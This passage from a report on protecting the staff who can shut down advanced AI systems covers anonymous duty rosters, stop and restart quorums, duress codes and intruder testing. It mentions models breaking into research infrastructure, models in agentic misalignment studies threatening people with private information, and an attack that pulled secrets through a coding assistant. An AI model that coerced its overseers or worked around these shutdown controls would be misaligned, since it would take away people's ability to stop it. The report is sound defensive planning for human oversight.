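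Invoices and expense claims can also record who is on shutdown duty. The duty phones should be on the company's general phone contract, under a broad cost code shared with other teams. Ruth shouldn't buy a replacement charger and claim it back under "shutdown duty", because the claim would connect her name to the role in the finance system. She also shouldn't add her loyalty number to a hotel booking for work, because that would link the booking to her personal account.

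RAND's level 5 includes separate procurement channels for different compartments, so that one compromised supplier can't expose them all. But if a supplier served only the 12 operators, its customer records would identify them. A company that wants two phone suppliers should divide a large part of its workforce between them, rather than reserve one for the operators.

### Logs and the links to keep

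Logs can link a person to a role account even when other measures keep the two separate. If Ruth signs in as herself and as Responder 7 from the same home connection, both logs will show the same internet address. Role logins should pass through a company gateway, so that ordinary logs show only the gateway's address. The gateway should still record the original address so that investigators can trace the use of a stolen credential, but nobody else should be able to read it.

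The company can't delete every link, because it must be able to find out who stopped a system or let it run. It can store the pieces in different places:

| Link kept for audit | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Role name to person | The sealed register, outside the operators' management |
| Phone or security key to role name | An equipment list held by a small security team |
| Decision to role name | The decision log, on media that nobody can overwrite |
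| Login to original internet address | A restricted gateway log, deleted after a fixed period |
| Invoice to team | The finance system, with no names or role names |

A thief with only the equipment list would learn which phone belongs to Responder 7, but not who carries it.

If role names change regularly but the decision log also records each phone's serial number, anyone reading the log can see that Responder 7 has become Responder 3. The serial number should stay out of that log, and the security team should archive old equipment lists separately.

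### Keeping AI assistants away from the roster

A workplace AI assistant can undo this separation without anyone breaking in. Suppose it can read the company's messages and calendars, and an engineer asks whom to contact about a strange alarm. Even without access to the roster, it might name Ruth because she told a colleague, "I can't, I'm on tonight."

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with broader permissions than its users may show them information from compartments they aren't allowed to enter. They also cite a 2025 case in which researchers showed that attackers could use a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, to extract code and secrets from private projects. Attackers outside the organization might therefore also be able to exploit an assistant's access.

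These tools are useful because of the same access. An assistant trained on an organisation's most important files can find valuable connections in them, but it could also reveal those connections to the wrong person (Fortune, 2026).

Limiting an assistant to files that the person asking can already open is a good start. It would keep the roster from most employees, but the assistant could still combine a dozen harmless messages that the engineer had permission to read and would never have compared. The company should therefore exclude more than the roster:

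- **The duty roster and paging records** show whom to pressure and when.
- **Personnel files** contain home addresses, family details and complaints.
- **Responders' private messages** may reveal a debt, an affair or a quarrel with a manager. In the agentic misalignment studies, models used private information of this kind to threaten people.

These exclusions should apply both to the systems that operators oversee and to general workplace assistants, because the two may be the same model. Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* starts from the fact that AI companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them. Ruth might ask an assistant to summarise her messages in the morning and have to stop another copy of it that night.

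A permission setting may not be enough to protect the roster from models like the ones that broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure in July. The roster is safest on a system with no connection to any AI tool or to the network where models run. If operators still want help with writing or code, a company can give them a small model on a separate machine. RAND's level 4 goes further and bans AI coding assistants that run outside the organisation.

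### Whether anonymous prompts hide the user

An operator might use an outside chatbot through a service that removes the user's name and internet address before passing on each prompt. The AI provider still sees the text. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (2026), Pham, Sheils and colleagues tested whether the provider could identify the writer from that text.

The September study used more than 175,000 real conversations from two collections, one of general chats and one of programmers working with AI coding agents. In each collection, the researchers treated the most recent quarter as anonymous. The simulated provider could tie earlier conversations to known users. It turned each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and looked for the known user whose conversations were most similar. It could also conclude that the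 writer was none of the known users.

A known user counted as identified if the provider correctly matched at least one of their anonymous conversations. Pham and colleagues set the method's threshold so that it would wrongly match a conversation from at most 10 percent of strangers.

| Users | Identified | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, about 30 known users | About 50–75% | No more than 5% |
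| General chat users, about 500–1,500 known users | Up to about 10% | No more than 1% |

The first figure is alarming but is based on very few people. The researchers had removed usernames, project names, file paths and web addresses, but many of the programmers were probably still working on the same projects, so the method may have been identifying the project more than the person. Ruth would still be at risk if she used one account to ask about her published monitoring software and an anonymous one to ask about the company's shutdown tools.

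Rewriting the prompts to change their style, or to replace names and other identifying details, barely helped. A single correct match was enough to identify a user, so the defence had to work in every conversation. A stricter defence, replacing words at random, made the programmers' conversations unintelligible, but the provider still identified roughly 40 to 50 percent of them.

The attack weakened when the provider's records were older, and it requires earlier conversations under the user's name. Without those, a provider can't identify the user this way, though it can still group some anonymous conversations by the same person. The grouping methods scored about 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines.

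The study doesn't show that providers do this. For an operator, the more likely danger is that someone steals or demands the records, or that the provider is a competitor. Ruth should not put shutdown work into outside chatbots, even without her name attached.

### Separation against the 30-minute limit

Every extra device or login uses up part of the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its teams to rule out an alarm. The alert may take another 30 minutes to arrive, so up to an hour could pass even if everyone met the targets.

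Raj reports that Control Room's delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. When a person has to decide, most of the delay in stopping a system is likely to come before anyone gives the instruction.

Suppose an alarm wakes Ruth at 3 a.m. She takes three minutes to get up and read the page on her personal phone, five to find and start a second phone in another room, and four to log in with a security key. Reading the evidence takes 12 minutes. She has used 24 of her 30 minutes, and a flat battery could use up the rest. If the page had gone to a charged, signed-in duty phone by her bed, she might have spent three minutes waking, one opening the alarm and the same 12 reading, leaving her 14 minutes.

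If Ruth runs out of time, the rule tells her to pause the run, so some delays will only cause an unnecessary stop. But if she can't log in to pause it, the run may continue. The stop command should therefore be the easiest thing for her to reach. A team can keep the path to it short with this checklist:

1. Send every urgent page to the duty phone first. Don't make the responder receive it on one device and open it on another.
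2. Keep the phone charged and beside the bed, with the sound on and any night-time silent mode off.
3. At the start of each shift, send a test page and check that the stop command opens.
4. Put the job number and the stop command on the first screen of the alarm.
5. Let the responder stop the job before logging in to see the restricted evidence.
6. If nobody acknowledges the page within three minutes, ring the phone and page the second responder.
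7. Keep a spare phone and security key in a known place, and print the conference line's number on a card without the company's name.
8. Record any emergency shortcut automatically, and review it the next day instead of asking for approval at night.

The three-minute limit is a starting point that a team should adjust after timing its own responders. If a security measure regularly delays them, the team should remove it from the emergency path before removing it elsewhere. A long login is reasonable for browsing old decision logs but not for stopping a run.

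### What a small team can sustain

A small team can afford most of these measures, such as creating role accounts, hiding a group's membership, buying duty phones and excluding folders from an AI assistant. The main burden is the attention needed to keep the arrangements working as people join, leave and change phones. This should be part of someone's job, because a neglected spare phone may be useless when the team needs it.

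Only a well-funded organisation is likely to sustain separate suppliers for different compartments, a separate network with its own capable AI models, an in-house paging service with engineers available at all hours, or frequent replacement and inspection of hardware. A small team that copies these measures could end up with a paging service that fails at night, which would be worse than trusting an outside supplier with role names.

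## Keeping the shutdown working when an operator is exposed or coerced

A company should expect some of its operators' names to get out, however carefully it separates their accounts, phones and homes. A friend may mention an operator's job at a party, or a stranger using a language model may correctly guess who an operator is. The company therefore has to give several operators the authority to stop the system, so that an adversary who finds one of them and threatens or bribes that person still can't keep it running.

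### Why stopping and restarting need different quorums

The quorum, meaning the number of people who must agree before an action takes effect, should be small for stopping a system and larger for restarting it. If any one of the authorized people can stop the system, an adversary has to compromise all of them to prevent a shutdown. Requiring three people to approve a restart means an adversary has to compromise three of them to force one.

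The US government guards against a similar pair of dangers with nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's August 2026 order, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons*, requires protection against "deliberate unauthorized use", such as a detonation that the national authorities haven't approved, and against "denial of authorized use", meaning an unauthorised act that prevents a weapon from working when it should. A forced restart of an AI system roughly corresponds to unauthorised use, and a blocked stop to denial. The order also tells officials to check whether a safeguard in one area weakens protection in another, as happens when a company sets the same high quorum for restarting a system and stopping it.

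Some cryptocurrency services already require fewer people to stop activity than to restart it, because they have to act fast when somebody is stealing funds. According to *Security Council*, from the payment network Relay, any one council member can suspend an account that is approved to withdraw money, but restoring the account takes a formal governance decision after an investigation. Centrifuge, a platform for digital investments, can also respond to an emergency instantly but needs several signers to resume fully.

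OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face breach, though it hasn't described a quorum. It immediately paused runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided one workload at a time which could safely resume. Many workloads involving Astra were still paused in mid-August.

### Five operators and one leaked list

Suppose a company has five operators, and an adversary has an independent 10 percent chance of neutralising each one, either by keeping them from acting or by making them do what the adversary wants.

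If any one operator can order a stop, the adversary has to neutralise all five to block it. The chance of that is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 0.00001. If three operators must agree, neutralising any three is enough, because only two are left. The chance of neutralising at least three is:

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0086

Unlike a shutdown, a restart is safer when several operators must agree to it. If each of the five operators independently has a 0.1 chance of being compromised, and any one of them can order a restart, the adversary's chance of compromising enough operators is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 0.41. If three must agree, that chance falls to 0.0086.

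These figures assume that finding one operator doesn't help the adversary find the rest. If there is a 5 percent chance that a single leaked list exposes all five and raises the adversary's chance against each to 80 percent, the chance of blocking a one-person stop becomes 0.95 × 0.1<sup>5</sup> + 0.05 × 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.016.

| Rule | Adversary's aim | No shared list | 5% chance of a leaked list |
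|---|---|---|---|
| One operator can stop | Block the stop | 0.00001 | 0.016 |
| Three must agree to stop | Block the stop | 0.0086 | 0.055 |
| One operator can restart | Force a restart | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Three must agree to restart | Force a restart | 0.0086 | 0.055 |

The possible leak of the operator list makes a blocked one-person stop about 1,600 times as likely. Hiring more operators helps little if their names go on the same list. With ten operators, the chance of a blocked stop would still be about 0.005. If the company kept five operators but divided the records so that a leak exposed only two of them, the chance of a blocked stop would fall to about 0.00004, and the chance of a forced three-person restart would fall from 0.055 to 0.017.

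The company should therefore keep the operators' identities secret from one another as well as from the public. Ruth needs to know the colleague she hands over to, but perhaps not the other three. The sealed register can be kept in separate envelopes, so that a custodian who looks up one name doesn't see the rest.

The 10 and 80 percent figures are invented, and an adversary would probably find it easier to silence an operator than to make one approve a restart. The calculation also covers only operators who are able to act. If three of the five are asleep with their phones off, the adversary has to neutralise only the other two, and the chance of blocking a stop rises to 0.01 even without a leak. Off-duty operators should keep a working stop command, and the paging system should contact them if nobody on duty answers.

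### What a one-person stop costs

If one operator is enough to stop a system, any coerced or mistaken operator can stop it. In the example, an adversary who wants the system stopped has a 0.41 chance of succeeding, the same as for a restart that needs only one operator.

On the forum of OpenZeppelin, a blockchain security company, the post *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?* argues against such a rule and favors two signers. It argues that pausing a program is never harmless, because it cuts off users and a clever adversary could time it to hurt a particular party. With five operators and no leak, a two-person rule would cut the chance of a forced stop from 0.41 to 0.08, but it would raise the chance of a blocked stop from one in 100,000 to about one in 2,200, and someone would have to wake the second person.

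One person should be enough to stop a training run. An unnecessary stop wastes expensive computing time, but engineers can usually resume from a saved copy. The case for letting one person act alone is weaker for a public service that hospitals rely on, where a sudden halt could itself injure people. The company can limit the harm by letting one operator stop a single job or cut off a model's tools, but requiring two to shut down the whole service. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Aave, a cryptocurrency lender whose emergency administrators can pause one pool of funds without closing the others.

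Another way to limit abuse is to make stops expire. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) proposes a "safe pause" for digital currencies. Any trustee can trigger it, but it ends automatically at a deadline, and nobody can pause the system again for some time after that. ZKsync, a blockchain network, lets three members of its security council freeze it for 12 hours, according to ZK Nation's *Schedule 3 ZKsync Security Council*.

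Having a pause expire automatically suits a currency, whose users could otherwise lose access to their money indefinitely. It would be dangerous for an AI system, which would start running again if nobody had agreed on what to do. An adversary could also force an unnecessary early pause, wait for it to end, and act during the period when nobody could order another. It would be safer to set a deadline for reviewing the stop and keep the system off if too few approvers turn up.

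Dismissing an alarm lets a suspect system keep running, so it has much the same effect as a restart. Few teams could collect three approvals at 3 a.m. within OpenAI's 30 minutes, but a company could require both responders on duty to agree before an alarm is dismissed, while letting either one stop the run alone. If neither answers, the software should stop the run, so that an adversary gains nothing by silencing them.

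### Publishing the names or hiding them

The people who look after the internet's root key work in public. The domain name system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that the addresses are genuine. The signatures depend on one root key, so anyone who misused it could help pass off false addresses as real.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the key holders by name, country and years of service. Fourteen cryptographic officers are split between two sites, and seven people hold shares of a recovery key. IANA, which coordinates the system, chooses them from the internet community and excludes anyone directly affiliated with the organisations that run the root.

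An attacker who kidnapped one officer would gain very little. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* explains that using the signing key normally takes three of the seven smart cards issued for a device, and that two more people are needed to open the safes. The cards are kept in deposit boxes, and under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), a box opens only with both the officer's key and a guard key that a staff member holds. Recovering certain master material takes five of the seven recovery holders, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. The officers also serve as witnesses, and one describes in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) how he checks seals and serial numbers during the ceremony.

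IANA can override this quorum if it has to. When too few officers can attend, its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) directs staff to reschedule if the current signatures will last long enough. If time allows, staff can ask the officers to send their keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging. As a last resort, they film themselves drilling open the boxes. An adversary who kept the officers away could therefore delay the signing but probably not prevent it, so the quorum mostly protects against secret misuse of the key.

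Intelligence services instead conceal the names of many of their staff. This can work for years, but with the CIA websites and the Milan phones, one link exposed many people at once. IANA publishes its participants' names, so they can't leak, and it designed its procedure on the assumption that an attacker already knows them.

IANA also has more time than an AI company. It usually holds four ceremonies a year, and one missing officer is an inconvenience. An AI company may have only minutes to stop a system, and publishing its responders' names would expose them as the leaked list does in the example. The company should keep secret who can order a stop, but it could name the people who approve restarts, since they have time to meet in person and explain their decision.

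Publicly naming the approvers still carries a risk. If it raised an adversary's chance of compromising each of five approvers from 10 to 30 percent, the chance of forcing a restart that needs three approvals would rise from 0.86 to 16 percent. The company would need further barriers, such as a waiting period and a separate engineer who has to enable the restart on site.

### What nuclear weapons rules add

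A quorum is useful only if its members can tell when something is wrong. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present for almost any operation with a nuclear weapon, and both must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step. A manager who approves whatever Ruth sends would not meet that standard. Anyone who helps to clear an alarm should read the evidence separately and form a view before hearing Ruth's.

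The rules for launching a missile are a poor model for stopping an AI system. In *The myth of the big red button*, an article for the US Air Force, Wiese explains that two crew members must turn their keys together, and that a launch takes votes from two separate crews. Several launch centres can also override one that tries to block an authorised launch. An AI company needs rules that let one operator stop the system, and that let colleagues who disagree undo the stop only through the restart quorum.

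People also grow lax about two-person rules in daily use. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that in 2013, launch crews at two US bases left the blast door of their control centre open while one of the two officers slept. The rules allowed one officer to nap, but only with the door closed. Overnight AI responders could easily slip in the same way, for example by sharing a PIN so that one of them can sleep.

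The US military also screens the people who handle nuclear weapons. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), an official interviews each candidate, reviews their personnel and medical records, and continues to watch their behaviour. Everyone in the programme must report problems that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. Wiese notes that the screening looks for people who might launch without an order or might not turn the key when told to. An AI company similarly worries about an operator who would stop a run for political reasons and one who would hesitate to stop an expensive run.

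Some of the programme's rules would suit a company well. Two people with only interim certification may not work as a pair. By the same rule, a company shouldn't put two newly appointed responders on a night shift together. An official can suspend someone for up to three months at a time, and for a year at most, without starting the process of removing them. The Department of Defense (2012) stated in an earlier instruction that losing certification was neither a punishment nor grounds for discipline.

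The programme also protects people who can't explain why they need to stop. If someone has confidentially reported being sexually assaulted, a medical officer can advise suspending them without revealing the reason. An operator facing blackmail could similarly ask a doctor or an outside adviser to take them off duty without telling their manager why.

Other parts of the military screening, such as reviews of medical, police and credit records, would be intrusive in a company, and employment law may forbid some of them. Staff who expected their employer to review their medical records might avoid treatment for fear of losing the role. The Department of Defense counts how many people it removes each year and why, but those counts can't show how many would have done harm. A careful interview, a duty to report approaches and an easy way to step aside seem a better choice for Ruth's team.

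| Practice | For a stop within minutes | For a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden names | Yes | Optional |
| Published names | No | Possible, with further barriers |
| Quorum of three or more | No | Yes |
| Meeting in person, with witnesses | No | Yes, for the most powerful systems |
| A second person who understands the evidence | Only to dismiss an alarm | Yes |
| Reserves chosen in advance | Yes, with working stop commands | Yes |
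| Reliability screening | Yes, within limits | Yes |

### Duress signals and their limits

A duress signal lets someone covertly tell colleagues that they are acting under threat. Usually, the operator has a normal code and a panic code. Both appear to work, but the panic code also sets off a silent alarm. In a survey of 281 people, *The password you hope you never use* found that respondents thought such codes would suit critical systems in society. This is evidence that people like the idea, but it doesn't show that a frightened person would remember the code.

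*Panic Passwords*, by Clark and Hengartner, assumes that the attacker knows how the scheme works, can watch what the victim types and can demand several attempts. Giving Ruth one normal code and one panic code works fairly well against an attacker who must avoid any alarm, because making her enter both would set one off. But the attacker can make her write down both codes and pick one at random, which avoids the alarm half the time. If she had four panic codes and one normal code, a random pick would avoid it only one time in five.

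Two codes work much less well against an attacker who needs only one genuine approval and doesn't mind an alarm, because that attacker can make Ruth enter both. Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account whenever somebody enters two different valid codes within a set time. This stops a robber who has to leave soon, but not an abusive partner or employer who can wait for the lock to end. On an operator's account, the lock should block dismissals and restarts but never the stop command.

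An adversary who wants to prevent a shutdown may not need Ruth to enter anything. They can take her phone so she can't use the panic code, and her team then has to treat her silence as the warning. A bribed operator won't send a signal, and one whose child is being threatened may not dare to.

The company also has to decide what the panic code does. If Ruth uses it while dismissing an alarm, her screen can show that the dismissal went through while the system alerts security staff and the other responder, who pause the run. Somebody watching the system would see the run stop and might blame her. Making it look as if the automatic monitor triggered the pause would give her some cover, though an attacker who knows the scheme may not believe it. The code is worth having in addition to the quorum, but a team shouldn't rely on it.

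### What to do when a name gets out

Suppose a stranger writes on a forum that Ruth can shut down her company's most powerful model. If the post contains a threat of violence, the company should call the police and get her household somewhere safe before doing anything else. Otherwise it can take these steps in order, most of them on the same day:

1. Confirm the exposure privately. One or two security staff should work out what the post reveals, without replying to it or asking around the office. They should talk to Ruth, who may recognise where the information came from. If they can't settle the matter within an hour or so, they should assume that an adversary has her name.
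2. Take her off duty without penalty. She keeps her on-call pay, and nothing goes on her disciplinary record, or the next operator in trouble will keep quiet. The company should move several people's shifts at once, because a change to hers alone could confirm the guess. It also needs a trained reserve ready. With four operators left instead of five, a one-person stop is ten times as easy to block, and an adversary could post names simply to empty the roster.
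3. Replace her credentials. Her power to approve restarts should go first, since that is what a coercer could use. Once the reserve's stop command works, the company can cancel her duty phone, security key and role name. Security guidance that Michael Lewellen co-wrote for OpenZeppelin recommends deciding in advance what triggers an emergency replacement. It also suggests changing keys routinely, for example three or four times a year, in case somebody has stolen one unnoticed.
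4. Protect the household. Kidnappers have seized relatives to put pressure on someone else, so this includes her partner, children and perhaps her parents. The company might pay for a hotel, a guard or a driver for the school run, and should repeat the search for her address online. It should ask the family what they want, because some people would rather stay at home with better locks.
5. Check who else the adversary could infer. If the name came from a leaked list, everyone on the list is exposed. If it came from a habit, such as a telling line in a biography, colleagues may share the habit. When most of the team is exposed, the company should bring in reserves whose names were never in the same records, and pause its riskiest runs until they are ready.
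6. Avoid confirming the name in public. The company should keep to its policy of neither confirming nor denying anyone's role, and ask colleagues not to defend Ruth online. A lawsuit over the post could put her job into court records. Asking the forum to remove her home address under its ordinary privacy rules doesn't require anyone to explain what she does.
7. Review the cause. Within a few weeks, someone outside the team should establish how the name got out and what to change. They should look for a fault in the arrangements before looking for a culprit.

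After the review, Ruth and the company can decide whether she returns. If strangers can still find her name and role, she may be safer in work where secrecy matters less, such as training other operators or approving restarts.

### Operators who leave the job

Certification for nuclear duties ends automatically when someone moves to a post that doesn't require it. An AI company can end a departing operator's access just as quickly, but an adversary may not know the operator has left and could still threaten them over a power they no longer have.

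Root key holders have some protection against this, because IANA also publishes the names of retired holders and the years they served. An attacker can see that they no longer have a key. Ruth's company can't publish a similar notice without confirming that she was an operator, so it should keep protecting her home for perhaps a year after she leaves and give her a contact she can still call if somebody approaches her.

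When Ruth leaves, the company should change the duress codes and the conference line. The quorums should work even if an adversary knows exactly how they operate. Ruth and the company can agree on a truthful description for her CV, such as "research on monitoring AI systems", and her references should use the same public job title. Otherwise, a future interviewer might learn from them what her biography left out.

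Replacing operators gradually also helps. At recent ceremonies, IANA has replaced one or two officers at a time, so experienced people remain. If half of an AI company's operators left in the same month, the rest would have to cover more nights alongside newcomers, and an observer might notice the sudden recruitment.

An operator who leaves angry is harder to plan for, because they might deliberately name former colleagues. The damage depends on how many colleagues they knew. If Ruth's replacement had met only one of the other four operators, the company would have one newly exposed operator to deal with instead of four.

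## Testing whether the separation holds

Ruth's colleagues already know that she is an operator, so they can't easily judge how well the company hides her role. The company can judge this better by hiring testers who know only public facts and asking them to look for its operators as an adversary would.

### What the testers do

The testers get the company's name. They try to identify people who can stop its AI systems, find those people's homes, and predict who will be on duty on particular nights. They seal their predictions until the shifts are over.

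The UK's Office for National Statistics ran a comparable test before it published detailed results from the 2011 census. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) describes how 18 testers, nearly all of them staff, each spent about three and a half hours trying to recognise people in draft tables, with internet access and up to £50 each for paid websites. They made more than 50 claims and gave their confidence in each. The organisers then checked the claims against the original census forms.

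The testers were often wrong even when they were highly confident. Only 47 percent of the claims they made with 80 to 100 percent confidence were correct, compared with 67 percent of those made with 60 to 79 percent confidence. There were too few claims to conclude much from that difference, but a company shouldn't treat a tester's confidence as proof of exposure. All but one of the claims concerned somebody the tester said they knew personally. Ruth's company might therefore run a second round with a former employee from another department, who would know things that a stranger wouldn't.

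A custodian of the sealed register should mark the testers' answers and not show them the results, which would give them a list of confirmed operators. The custodian also has to allow for lucky guesses. If 12 of the 60 monitoring researchers are operators, a tester who picks ten of the 60 at random will get two right on average. A tester would get five or more right by chance only about 2 percent of the time, so that result would suggest a real leak.

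### Consent and legal limits

The company should ask all 60 researchers for permission, because consent forms signed only by operators would identify them. Ruth may feel unable to refuse her employer, so an outside intermediary should collect the answers and keep refusals from her managers. Before the testers research anyone in depth, they give the name to the intermediary, who tells them only whether they may continue. The testers will learn from these replies who belongs to the monitoring group, but not which members are operators.

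Testers can read public pages and buy ordinary people-search reports. They shouldn't break into accounts, impersonate anyone, buy stolen data, contact or follow the people they are researching, or visit anyone's home. A lawyer should check the plan against local laws on data protection, computer misuse and harassment before work begins.

Relatives need separate protection because they never agreed to the risk, and a search can find them quickly. *Information Environment* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a search by the agency's own investigators under an approved plan. Starting from a military press release about a service member who had finished sniper training, they found the person's date of birth and photographs of family members.

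Ruth's company should exclude relatives from the test by default and let only adults opt in. If her brother's public post shows her house, the tester can note that the post exists, then stop without copying anything. Ruth can then speak to him. These limits make the test less realistic, since an attacker would keep going.

Testers will also name people who aren't operators. The company should offer those people help with their own exposure and then delete the notes about them.

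### Handling what testers find

A finished test file could be as dangerous as a stolen roster. The census testers signed a confidentiality declaration, and the organisers locked away the testers' notebooks and wiped the laptops after each session. The organisers also warned them that websites might store their searches, and that some sites let people pay to see who had looked them up. A burst of searches for 12 particular researchers would be an indicator, so Ruth's testers should run the same searches for everyone who consented.

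If testers find a home address, they should tell the intermediary the same day, so that Ruth can start getting it removed before the final report. The report should describe the source and the fix without repeating the address. The people responsible for the fix must be able to read the report.

### Who should run the test

The Department of Defense's *DoD Operations Security (OPSEC) Program Manual* (2008) requires two kinds of review. An organisation's own staff assess every year whether current procedures are likely to protect critical information. Every three years, or when a commander asks, outside experts join a larger survey and use the collection techniques of known adversaries under written rules of engagement. The assessments must not attribute faults to individuals or be used as punishment.

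Operators' names also fall under SC-38, the operations security control in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a broader security standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Cloudaware's *SC-38 Operations Security*, the control requires an organisation to choose measures that protect key information throughout a system's life. The accompanying discussion, which myctrl.tools reproduces, counts user identities, suppliers and testing protocols as critical information. Ruth's company should therefore protect the test plan as well as the names. But because SC-38 leaves the choice of measures open, compliance is weak evidence that a stranger couldn't find her.

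The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), offers testers a more practical standard. Its guidance *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who searches public records, uses AI chatbots and questions people who might know more. For valuable data, organisations should also consider intruders who have specialist skills or are willing to commit crimes. The ICO doesn't treat an educated guess as a disclosure of personal data. That is too lenient for protecting operators, because an attacker can try several names.

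| Method | Main strength | Main weakness | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal assessment | Staff can check calendars, invoices and access lists | They already know the answer and may spare their managers | Every year |
| Outside assessors | They start with an adversary's ignorance | They cost more, and their firm holds sensitive notes | Every year at first, then at least every three years |
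| AI-assisted search | The company can afford to repeat it for the whole group | It produces false matches, and the AI provider may keep the names | Every three months |

The frequencies for outside and AI-assisted tests are a judgement, but cost shouldn't prevent quarterly searches. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per attempt for their deanonymisation agent, so one attempt for each of the 60 researchers would cost at most $240, though people would still have to check the results. The company shouldn't give the names to a model that its operators oversee.

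Running last quarter's model alongside the newest one helps explain a change in results. If both models find more than last quarter's test did, the company has probably leaked more. If only the new model does, the old material has become easier to exploit.

### Four useful measures

**The remaining anonymity set** is eight if the testers narrow the 60 researchers to eight people, including Ruth. The testers should give each candidate a probability, because the count can mislead: they may think Ruth is much more likely than the other seven to be the person they are looking for. The ICO describes a related standard, *k*-anonymity, in which each record in a dataset must match at least *k* − 1 others. The company could set a minimum of 20 candidates and treat anything smaller as a fault.

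**The cost of identifying one operator** should include the time of testers who fail. Suppose three testers work 40 hours each at $100 an hour, spend $300 on records and correctly identify two operators. Each identification took 60 hours of work and cost $6,150. A single professional hacker at RAND's OC2 level, with a budget of up to $10,000, could afford that. If the testers identify nobody, the company should report that identifying an operator takes more than 120 hours and $12,300, not that it is impossible.

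**The return rate** is the share of removed exposures that reappear. If the company removes 40 listings of home addresses and ten reappear within three months, the rate is 25 percent. New listings belong in a separate count, since they may come from a different source.

**The response time** counts from when a fact becomes public, even if the company notices it later. Suppose a conference website mentions Ruth's shutdown duties on Monday, the company notices on Thursday, and the website removes the line on Friday. The response time is four days, including the three before the company noticed.

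The Department of Defense counts something as a vulnerability only if an adversary can collect the information, analyse it and act in time to do harm. A four-day response is therefore too slow for a leak about tonight's shift but may be fast enough for an old biography. The company should report its slowest response as well as its average, since one long delay could give an attacker enough time.

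### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers identify none of the 12 operators. If they have the same chance *p* of identifying each one, and each attempt is independent, the chance of finding nobody is (1 − *p*)<sup>12</sup>. The upper 95 percent confidence limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>12</sup> = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/12</sup> ≈ 0.22

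The testers' true success rate could therefore be as high as 22 percent per operator. At that rate, another test of the same kind would have a 95 percent chance of identifying at least one of the 12 operators, and an adversary who wants to force a stop may need only one.

A larger test gives a tighter limit. If testers look for the homes of 30 consenting researchers and find none, the limit is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup>, or 9.5 percent. The company would need 59 failed searches to bring the limit below 5 percent, so it would have to include almost the whole monitoring group. It can do this for home addresses, but it has only 12 operators whose roles testers can look for.

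The attempts may not be independent either. If one badly protected document names all 12 operators, the testers will probably find everyone or no one. In the extreme case, the test amounts to a single attempt, and finding no one is compatible with a success rate of up to 95 percent.

These limits apply to the testers, and a real adversary may be much better at identifying operators. RAND's OC3 attackers could assign ten professionals for months, while the company might hire three people for a week and forbid them to use stolen data or question operators' relatives. If the testers are half as likely as the adversary to identify a given operator, the 22 percent limit becomes 44 percent for the adversary, and if they are a quarter as likely, it becomes 88 percent.

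Nobody can measure that gap exactly, but the company can catch very weak testers by including a task it knows to be possible. For example, it might ask them to find the previous employer of a volunteer who isn't an operator, after confirming that the answer is public but hard to find. If they fail to find the employer, their failure to find Ruth means little.

### When to test again

Information that was safe to publish last year may identify someone now. The ICO gives the example of a public authority that released yearly statistics about a programme's participants for three years. It refused in the fourth because there were fewer participants, a high-profile event had given people a reason to identify them, and the press had published more about the programme. Ruth's company could face all three changes in one month if several researchers left soon after a widely reported shutdown.

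| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| A new AI model that is good at search | Everything already public, using the new model |
| A data breach at the company, a supplier or a broker | Whether the leaked records connect names with roles, phones or homes |
| A publication about an incident or shutdown procedure | Whether testers can tell who wrote it or took part, ideally before it appears |
| A public shutdown | Whether posts, absences or arrivals at the office reveal who responded |
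| A new hire | Old accounts, the new biography and the job advertisement |
| A departure | The leaver's new CV, and how many similar colleagues remain |

Most of these checks can be small. The check after a departure might take an afternoon. A breach that exposes the list of operators would justify a full outside test once the company has dealt with the immediate danger. The Department of Defense also calls for an extra assessment when there is evidence that an adversary is trying to obtain critical information.

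### Whether security training changes behaviour

If a test finds careless habits, the company may want to train all its staff. The best evidence on security training is about phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get people to click a link or give up a password. Employers test their staff with harmless fake messages and often show a lesson to anyone who clicks.

| Study | Design | Main result |
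|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Randomised trial, more than 19,500 healthcare staff, eight months | Lessons after a click reduced failures by about 2% |
| *CERIAS 2026 Annual Security Symposium* | Comparison with an untrained group | Interactive training raised reporting by 37% |
| *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* | Randomised groups, with some confounding left | Susceptibility fell by 52% in six to eight months |
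| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 university staff, not randomised | A click followed by a lesson raised the chance of the next click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points |

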